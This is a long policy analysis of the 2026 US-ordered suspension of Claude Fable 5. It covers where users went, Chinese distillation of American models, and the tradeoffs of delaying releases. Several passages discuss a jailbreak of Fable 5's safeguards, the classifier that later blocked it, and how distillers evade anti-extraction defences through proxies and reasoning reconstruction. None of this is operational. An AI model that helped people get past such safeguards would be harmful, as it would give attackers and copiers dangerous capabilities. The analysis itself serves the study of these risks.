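A low price can make up for some lack of ability, because an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each attempt with Kimi K3 has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten works is 65%, the same as for a single attempt with the best American models. But on a real network, the defenders might notice the first few failures.

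## Where users went when the United States withdrew Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5, its best public model, three days after release, and a Chinese company launched a cheap and capable alternative the next day. This came close to an experiment on where users go when a popular model is withdrawn, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### From release to return

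Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models on. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping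 US Order* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model.

Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and pointed out that his own model was fully open (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). Zhipu released the weights on 17 June.

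On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. The government had imposed the shutdown and Anthropic had objected throughout, but for customers it was a sudden withdrawal regardless of who made the decision.

### What each side thought the danger was

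The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the hacking ability of Mythos. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the warning came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account on social media. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or take the model down, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks thought the refusal was inconsistent because Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

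Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. The bypass had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. This is a marginal-risk argument. Anthropic added that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed to some degree, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

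Anthropic's later tests supported the narrow claim. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic named could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, so outsiders could at least try to check it.

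The tests do not fully resolve Sacks's concern about what lay behind the safeguards. A bypass that yields nothing new today still shows that the safeguards have a gap, and the model underneath was better at hacking than any other. The gap is more worrying if it makes a wider one more likely. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a technique that unlocked a broad range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

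Sacks had said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the flaw, and that is roughly what happened. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said only that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", so it is unclear whether he had insisted on any of these promises.

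Anthropic also wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for the shutdown looks weaker, but this account comes from Anthropic.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a milder version of the same treatment when the White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that OpenAI complied when it launched the model on 26 June. The company said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". About 20 organisations had access for 13 days before the public launch on 9 July, according to the newsletter writer aicentral in *The Undercut*.

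Displacement is even harder to measure for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI's customers lost nothing they already had and nobody can count the people who would have used GPT-5.6 in those two weeks. The two restrictions overlapped from 26 to 30 June, when the public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. During those days, a customer who wanted the newest American model could not get it by moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, but could still move to GPT-5.5 or stay with Anthropic and use Claude Opus 4.8.

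### Chinese models were already gaining

The most frequently cited figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use any of several hundred models. In May, its customers used about as many tokens from the top American laboratories as from the top Chinese ones. In June, Hindustan Times reports, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled.

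If American and Chinese models were each used at a level of 100 in May, American use was 167 in June and Chinese use was 300. Use of American models therefore grew, even though Fable 5 was missing for more than half of June. Their share of the two countries' combined use fell from half to about 36%.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 probably can't account for much of China's 200 extra units. Vercel, a company that hosts web software, runs a service similar to OpenRouter called AI Gateway, whose customers tend to be businesses with finished products. In Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), Fable 5 drew 22 requests in its first four days for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. If the same ratio held on OpenRouter, Opus 4.8 made up *all* American use there, and every lost request went to a Chinese model, the withdrawal would explain about 37 of the 200 units.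 The second assumption is plainly false, and the other two favor the idea that Fable 5's users moved to Chinese models. The estimate is still rough, and the true figure could be higher, because it treats all requests as equally long and leaves out the users Fable 5 would have gained if it had stayed.

The shift had also begun months earlier. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* puts Chinese models' share above 30% in every week since 8 February, compared with an average of 11% the year before. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row by 22 November, so their lead began in the week ending 3 May, more than a month before Anthropic released Fable 5.

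aicentral writes that Chinese models surged among American firms during the shutdown, as companies found that cheaper models were good enough. But the evidence offered is a peak of 46% at some point in June, on a share that had been rising since February. A claim about the shutdown needs figures for the weeks just before it and just after.

Vercel's monthly figures come closer. They cover four Chinese laboratories that serve their own open-weight models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu.

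| Month in 2026 | Fable 5 | DeepSeek's share of tokens | The four laboratories' share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Not yet released | Under 1% | Under 4% | About 61% |
| May | Not yet released | 17% | Under 4% | 65% |
| June | Available 9–12 June | 22.6% | Under 4% | 61% |
| July | Available all month | About 25% | 8.6% | 65% |

DeepSeek's token volume jumped in May, before Fable 5 was released, so the withdrawal did not cause the increase. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) shows that DeepSeek's share of spending stayed near 1%, so customers were giving it a large amount of work that cost them very little.

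Anthropic's share of spending fell by four points in June. The shutdown may have caused the drop, although the share had been just as low in April. Because total spending grew by 27%, Anthropic's revenue on the gateway still rose by about 19%. OpenAI's share rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, while the Chinese laboratories stayed below 4%. Most of the share Anthropic lost therefore seems to have gone to OpenAI, another American company.

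Spending figures understate how much work moved to Chinese models, because those models are so cheap. A customer who replaces a dollar's worth of Claude with DeepSeek may spend a few cents. Token counts, by contrast, exaggerate China's market gains. Neither measure shows whether a particular Fable 5 customer moved.

Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 28.4% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway on 24 June, twelve days into the shutdown. That was about the same as their average for the whole month. If many users had switched to them after 12 June, the share that day should have been well above the average. Their share reached 62% on 22 August, more than seven weeks after Fable 5 came back. One day can be unusual, but most of the growth did not depend on Fable 5 being unavailable.

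### A new model, a low price and an unusual market

GLM-5.2's growth is especially hard to attribute to the shutdown. Its daily use on Vercel's gateway grew about fiftyfold between 16 June, when it became available there, and the end of the month, and it was the eleventh most-used model in the final week. But it arrived after the shutdown, so there is no record of its use while Fable 5 was available. Any good new model grows quickly from almost nothing, and some of GLM-5.2's use came from people who had been using Zhipu's older models.

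Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, when both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Kimi K3's daily use tripled between its launch week and the last week of July. A Chinese model could evidently win a lot of work without an American model being withdrawn.

Even without the withdrawal, price was a strong reason to switch. GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8 and performed well on programming. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* also describes American companies moving from flat subscriptions to billing by the token, which showed corporate customers what each task cost them. Amazon, Uber and Walmart were among the customers that capped employees' use or pushed employees towards cheaper models.

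Most of the customers who publicly explained their choice of model cited cost. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for its engineers and halved its AI costs, according to OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026). Neither account mentions the shutdown. By contrast, Jon Gordner, who runs Comment.io, a young software company, told WNYC in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his staff spent two or three weeks fixing its mistakes.

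Fable 5's users could also switch to Anthropic's other models, which were still running. A company that already had a contract for Claude could move to Opus 4.8 without finding a new supplier or checking a Chinese one. Customers who did this add nothing to s in the calculation, and no published figure shows how many there were.

OpenRouter is an imperfect guide to the market because it counts only the traffic that passes through it. Yicai Global points out that this leaves out laboratories' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates OpenRouter's revenue in July at $140 million a year, from a fee of about 5%, so its customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year. That is a large sum, but people who use a marketplace to compare models are more likely than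 most to leave over price. Even so, Anthropic took over half of all spending on OpenRouter with about an eighth of the tokens.

A broader measure, based on purchases tracked by the expense-management company Ramp, moved much less. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that among Ramp's American business customers that buy AI, the share paying for a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. That share overstates how many use Chinese models, because the same platforms also offer American ones.

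### What investors thought

Zhipu's share price is the most dramatic evidence, but probably the least useful. It had closed at HK$1,097 before the shutdown. Caixin's *智谱盘中一度涨近48% 新模型GLM-5.2已全量开放* (2026) reports that it touched HK$1,620 on Monday 15 June, a rise of almost 48%. Toyo Keizai's *｢中国版アンソロピック｣智譜AIの時価総額20兆円超えは妥当なのか* (2026) reports a high of HK$2,980 on 22 June, over 25 times its January IPO price. Zhipu was then worth more than HK$1 trillion, or about $128 billion.

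Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Shen that the rally showed "the market immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created". The Chinese broker Orient Securities also expected customers to replace Claude with leading Chinese models.

They may have been right about what some investors were thinking. But Zhipu had just released GLM-5.2, its best model yet. Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*, notes that by 22 June a ranking of models for building web pages had placed it second in the world, behind only Fable 5. Even there, the model's quality is hard to separate from the effect of the withdrawal, because nobody could use Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 was therefore the highest-ranked model available. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, links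 the stock's first-day jump to users driven away by rising American prices.

If investors had expected Claude's customers to spread across Chinese suppliers, shares in MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory listed in Hong Kong, should have risen as well. Sing Tao Headline's *Anthropic下架新模型 有利国产替代憧憬 智谱曾升逾47% 大幅跑赢MiniMax* (2026) reports that they were down 1.7% on the morning Zhipu's shares jumped. This suggests that investors were buying Zhipu because of GLM-5.2 in particular. But JPMorgan had raised its target price for Zhipu that day and cut MiniMax's by more than half, which alone could explain the difference.

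Even if it could be read cleanly, Zhipu's share price would show only what investors hoped the company might earn over many years, not whether any users had switched. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, reports that the company was considering selling new shares worth billions of dollars. If it did so, the rally would have helped a Chinese competitor raise money that lasted well beyond the nineteen-day gap.

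### Did the users come back?

When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, its daily use on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its level before the shutdown. It soon accounted for 13.2% of all spending there, second only to Opus 4.8. Vercel notes that changing models on the gateway takes one line of code.

Nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 in July had not used it before. Vercel concludes that the work returned but the customers were different. Most of the original users may have left for good and been replaced by others. But the figure could also mean very little, because June's teams had only four days to try the model and July's had a month. If 100 teams used it in June and all of them returned in July along with 900 new ones, nine in ten of July's teams would still be new. Vercel does not give the share of June's teams that returned, which would settle the question.

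Anthropic's share of all spending on the gateway was 65% in May, before Fable 5 existed, and 65% in July. Its share of spending on coding, the largest use, was more than 80% in July.

The Chinese laboratories made their first real gains in spending in July, more than doubling their share to 8.6%. Almost all of the growth came from Zhipu and Moonshot, which both had strong new models out, and most of the share that the large American laboratories lost was Google's, even though Google had not withdrawn anything. This suggests that the shutdown was not the main cause. It is still a possible one, because companies need a few weeks to test a new supplier, so a reaction to the shutdown in June could appear in July's spending.

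American models kept falling further behind Chinese ones on OpenRouter. By the second week of September, Chinese models were handling 61.2 trillion tokens a week and American models 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In late November, among the nine most-used models, the Chinese ones handled 111 trillion and the American ones 19 trillion. Fable 5 was available throughout this period, so even if its absence in June contributed to the trend, its return did not reverse it.

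So the case gives little support to the claim that a short withdrawal loses a large part of the market, and hardly any to the claim that the loss is permanent. Lost trust is a more believable harm. Hindustan Times reports that the shutdown prompted many companies to examine their dependence on a single lab and experiment with open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technologist, called it a "shot across the bow". A company that sets up a backup in June may not send it much work until the next shutdown, so lost trust would barely appear in the summer's figures.

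Customers had no notice of the withdrawal and no return date, and the government gave few reasons in public. Postponing a model nobody has used yet doesn't break anything customers have built. A planned delay would therefore likely damage trust less than the Fable 5 withdrawal did. The withdrawal lasted nineteen days, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of a long delay.

### How much risk the shutdown avoided

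This usage data doesn't measure safety, because tokens on a gateway come overwhelmingly from ordinary customers. No one has published a count of the attacks the shutdown prevented, or of the attackers who switched to GLM-5.2.

Anthropic's tests suggest that withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to reduce the risk from the bypass that Amazon reported, because an attacker could get the same results from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. A determined attacker would certainly have switched. In the calculation, k for that task was about 1 from the first day, so GLM-5.2's launch made no difference.

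The answer changes if somebody was about to find a much wider bypass. The nearest Chinese models were far behind Mythos at building working attacks, so the shutdown could have kept a dangerous ability out of criminals' hands for as long as it lasted. That would have justified it if the chance of such a discovery within the three weeks was high enough. Nobody is known to have found such a bypass before 12 June or in the weeks after 1 July that these accounts cover, but that doesn't prove there was no risk. The improved classifier is a more definite gain, though Anthropic could have trained it with the model still on sale, as it had wanted to.

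But the order hurt people who defend computer systems, because it also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic's Glasswing partners were using to find and repair flaws. The partners lost access for two weeks, and those outside the approved American group lost it for longer.

The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it through distillation, according to a source cited by Semafor and relayed by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic answered that officials had not raised this in their talks about the bypass, and that it blocks access from inside China. If the suspicion was correct, the shutdown's main benefit would have been to deny a Chinese laboratory the model's answers for nineteen days, and customer figures could not show this.

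## Whether a held-back model slows the countries that follow

Chinese laboratories use the output of American models to train their own. Withholding a new model denies them some of that material, but how much this slows them depends on how much of their progress comes from American models.

### How a follower drafts

The best-documented way for a follower to benefit from a leader's model is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A laboratory at the frontier has no better model to imitate, so it relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend over half their computing power on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can collect the successful attempts without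 spending computing power on the failures. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Toner (2026) told the US Senate that, by Anthropic's count, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September Anthropic reported over 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, most of them from Alibaba. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw such distillation, in which a firm trains its model on another model's outputs, so it isn't a neutral source. But *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents reviewed by Reuters show distillation spreading from research into ordinary industry.

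Followers also save money by waiting until datasets and training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) get cheaper. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits, gets the same training for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings elsewhere.

A follower that knows a method works can avoid many failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months. Ideas also spread through papers, job changes and gossip, and spies can steal methods or model weights.

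A delayed release cuts off only part of this:

| What the follower uses | If the leader delays release | If the leader slows development |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the new model | Unavailable until release | Available later |
| Answers from older models | Still available | Still available |
| Cheaper data and environments | Still available | Available later |
| Proven methods | Available if results or details get out | Available later |
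| Stolen weights | Still possible, and more valuable | Still possible, but with less to steal |

A limited release may also give followers some of the model's answers, if one of the chosen users passes them on. A laboratory that withholds a model but announces what it can do still tells its followers which methods are worth looking for.

### The estimate of six and a half months

The most widely used figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. As ChinaTalk explains it, IFP starts with the top American labs' computing power, which is about 16 times that of the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how ability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5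 months. The remaining lead is close to the seven months that Epoch AI measures.

If a lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, IFP's figures imply a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

Winning back half the lead then has the same effect as cutting the ratio from 16 to 4. This agrees with 80,000 Hours, which compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

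The rule also shows how much depends on whose computers one compares:

| Comparison | Ratio | Lead the rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| Top laboratories (IFP) | 16 | 13 months |
| Anthropic's 2025 spending against MiniMax's and Zhipu's combined (Epoch AI) | Over 10 | Over 11 months |
| Whole countries (Parrack) | 9 | 10 months |
| One leading American laboratory against a Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | 3.5 | 6 months |

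If the last of these ratios is right, computing power alone would produce about the lead that Epoch AI measures, leaving nothing for distillation to explain. If one of the others is right, something else must be helping China stay as close as it is. The higher ratios seem right for start-ups such as Zhipu, which built some of the strongest Chinese models of 2026 on a small fraction of Anthropic's budget. So the drafting effect may be large for some Chinese laboratories and small for others.

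Estimates of how much distillation and other factors help China also depend on the size of the real American lead. In Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment finds Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A ChinaTalk article suggests adding two months to Epoch's average, because American laboratories keep finished models to themselves for longer. If computing power alone would give American laboratories a 13-month lead and the true lead is nine months, distillation and everything else that helps China account for only four months.

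ChinaTalk nevertheless thinks drafting saves China somewhat more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it. Added to a nine-month lead, that would put an unaided China more than 15 months behind, which is more than IFP's compute ratio can explain. American laboratories may have other advantages, such as better staff, but if those explain the difference, the estimate is no longer based on chips.

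Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can produce a several-fold saving in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one. IFP's estimate of a fourfold gain is consistent with this, although both estimates rely on the same DeepSeek experiments. In those, distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on a science test and multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test, so any single figure depends on what is counted. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. If the current lead is three to six months, as Hindustan Times reports, this would mean that distillation shortens it by slightly less than three to six months.

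### Delaying a release and slowing development

IFP's figures help explain why ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve a follower's real lag behind the best American model, public or private. Suppose a follower always trails the best public American model by seven months. If the Americans keep their best model private for six extra months, the follower ends up 13 months behind it. IFP estimates that the follower could stay about that close with no help, so a longer delay would set it back little further.

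This conclusion holds even if the drafting effect is small, because the American laboratory keeps working at full speed during the delay. The gap could shrink only indirectly, for instance if lost sales left the laboratory with less money for research.

ChinaTalk expects limits on development, by contrast, to use up part of the lead. By the rule above, laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose 3.25 months, and those that gave up three-quarters would lose 6.5, which is roughly the whole current lead. Only a moderate cut therefore looks compatible with staying ahead. ChinaTalk suggests pairing such limits with release delays, so that the follower has less of the leader's work to build on while the leader slows down.

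The chip calculation can't measure how much time a country would lose by limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. If such automation is about to speed up AI development, a country that gave it up alone could lose far more than a few months.

### The nine-to-one advantage

Parrack's argument depends on America's advantage in computing power, so it would hold even if Chinese laboratories learned nothing from American ones. He estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good, which is roughly the square root of the compute advantage. Research speeds up by less than the increase in compute because more chips allow more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

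Parrack also calculates how much computing power each country would have left for other work. If China has one unit of computing power and puts half of it into research, it has half a unit left. If one American laboratory matched that research, the United States would have 8.5 of its nine units left, or 17 times as much as China. If three American laboratories each matched it, the United States would have 15 times as much.

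His ratio is lower than IFP's because he compares countries and IFP compares leading laboratories. Both ratios can be right if the American laboratories control a larger share of their country's chips than the Chinese laboratories do of theirs. For example, if the American laboratories had half of America's chips and the Chinese laboratories had 28% of China's, a ratio of nine to one between the countries would become 16 to one between the laboratories. Who builds the best model depends most on the ratio between the largest project on each side, which neither figure quite measures.

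China could change that last ratio by pooling its chips. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China puts two-thirds of its AI computing power into one national project while America's stays divided. The Chinese project then has 10% of the world's AI computing power, and the largest American project has 15–20%. By IFP's rule, an advantage that small gives a lead of only two or three months.

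The scenario uses shares from 2024, when the group thought America had five times China's computing power. If America has nine times as much, the same pooling would leave the largest American project with about three times the computing power of the Chinese one, worth perhaps five or six months. Pooling is still the best objection to Parrack's argument, because an overall nine-to-one advantage helps research little if no American project can use most of it.

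Both arguments also depend on export controls. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies smuggle some of these chips and buy others legally, but rent most of them in foreign data centres. If controls failed badly enough to double China's computing power, the rule implies that the United States would lose 3.25 months, half of what IFP attributes to distillation.

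Enforcement seems to work. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that controls slow China in the near term but have also pushed it to build its own chip industry. Domestic chips already had 41% of the Chinese market in 2025. The compute advantage is therefore a reason to think America can slow down in the next few years without losing its lead, but a weaker one for the 2030s.

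### Chinese ideas

Chan also thinks distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so they have worked hard on efficiency, and an American delay wouldn't undo that work. They build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, store parameters with less precision, and process long texts more efficiently.

Epoch AI replies that a new method narrows a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so American ones can use them too. The American laboratories are also richer, so they can run more experiments, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for local prices. This is a good reason to doubt that efficiency will put Chinese laboratories ahead. It doesn't show that they would stop improving without American models to copy,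 and nobody quoted here expects them to.

### If the defences already work

Delaying a release can only deny followers what they could have taken from the released model. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and screen for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic has also started charging for requests that its model refuses as suspected distillation.

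If these defences hold, much of the drafting effect has already gone, and withholding a model would add little. But it matters whether they cut the data that followers can collect by 90% or by 99%. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, still more than that amount, while a 99% cut would have left it with only 1 billion. This is a rough guide, since newer models may need more data.

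Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

The defences look weakest in programming. A customer who uses Claude to write software has to see what it does, because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine. A follower can record those actions, run the code to check it, and train on whatever passes, without seeing any hidden reasoning. MiniMax's campaign, which made up about 13 million of the early exchanges, concentrated on this kind of work, and Alibaba's later campaign also targeted software engineering. Programming skill feeds directly into hacking and AI research, so delaying a release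 may still add the most protection, beyond the existing defences, in the areas where ability is most dangerous.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told his staff in July that they would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let China overtake. *The Imitation Trap* also cites a report that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang's admission suggests that distillation makes a difference, but he did not say how large it is.

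Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that large Chinese technology companies need distillation less than start-ups do because they have more data of their own. The accusation against Alibaba suggests that large companies distill too, though they may still find it easier to give up.

If Zhang is right about copying, a long American delay would slow Chinese laboratories at first. But they could learn to manage without American models, which would make the next delay less effective.

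### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

The most specific accusation that a lab had used a leading model to catch up came in July 2026, soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for this that switched between means of access to avoid detection. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US does not allow companies to export to China, and had used others in Thailand.

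Moonshot had not responded at the time. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

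The release dates cast doubt on Kratsios's distillation claim. Apart from three days in June, Fable had been on public sale for only about two weeks when Kimi K3 came out. In Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute says nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in that time. Nathan Lambert says everyone would have a Kimi K3 if copying were enough. He argues that distillation mainly passes on a model's style, and that reaching Fable's level takes reinforcement learning on a huge scale.

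These objections make it very unlikely that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mainly from Fable. They don't rule out a late round of training on a modest number of Fable's answers. Moonshot may well also have distilled earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had already alleged. If it did, holding back Fable would have done little to stop Kimi K3, because Moonshot would have learned from models that Anthropic had been selling for months. Delaying a release does more to slow a follower's next model than the one it is about to release.

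Hancock also says that if American models stopped improving, Chinese progress would slow but continue.

### How much slower?

IFP estimates a distance in months, but the lag formula needs d, the fraction of normal progress that a follower loses while the leader withholds a model. Converting one to the other requires guessing how quickly the loss builds up. If drafting is worth 6.5 months and a follower would lose all of that over about a year, d is roughly a half. Over the same period, d is about a third if drafting is worth four months, and about a sixth if defences have already removed half of those four months. If the defences stop nearly all drafting, or if the smaller compute ratio is correct, d is close to zero.

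The evidence therefore allows anything from almost no slowdown to about a half. The upper end would require a delay to cut off every kind of drafting, which it doesn't. The lower end is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's experience and the effort other companies put into getting Claude's answers. A slowdown of 10% to 30% seems more likely if all the leading American laboratories delay together. On that guess, a six-month delay would postpone a foreign substitute by about three weeks to two months. At the upper end of the full range, it would postpone one by about three months.

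When American laboratories slow development instead, drafting helps them keep their lead longer. Suppose they have a lead of six and a half months and cut their speed in half. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on theirs, the lead lasts 13 months. If a fifth of Chinese progress comes from drafting and slows in proportion to American progress, the lead lasts about 16 months. If half of it does, the lead lasts 26 months.

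MTS Live's *America First* proposes measuring what share of each foreign release depends on public American models. Nobody publishes that figure, but if the new defences against distillation hold, laboratories could learn something from how far Chinese models fall behind. Ahmed already links a possible nine-month lag partly to the crackdown on distillation, but chip controls tightened at the same time and may also have contributed.

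All these figures are for American laboratories acting together. If Anthropic alone holds back a model, the slowdown is probably very small. It may be larger in programming if Claude is the model Chinese developers most want to copy.

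## What the months gained by holding back are used for

Even if foreign laboratories don't slow down, a company that holds back a model usually has a few months before a close substitute appears. If nobody repairs anything in that time, the same attacks happen later with someone else's model. Two American companies held back models in 2026 for different reasons. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public while others used it to repair software, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved.

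### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not put the model on sale, but gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Many others depend on the software these organisations write or run, so one repair can protect millions of users.

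Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that organisation could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the partners had a rough deadline.

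Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had this one. Everyone else had to wait for the partners' fixes to reach them as software updates.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a good deal of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

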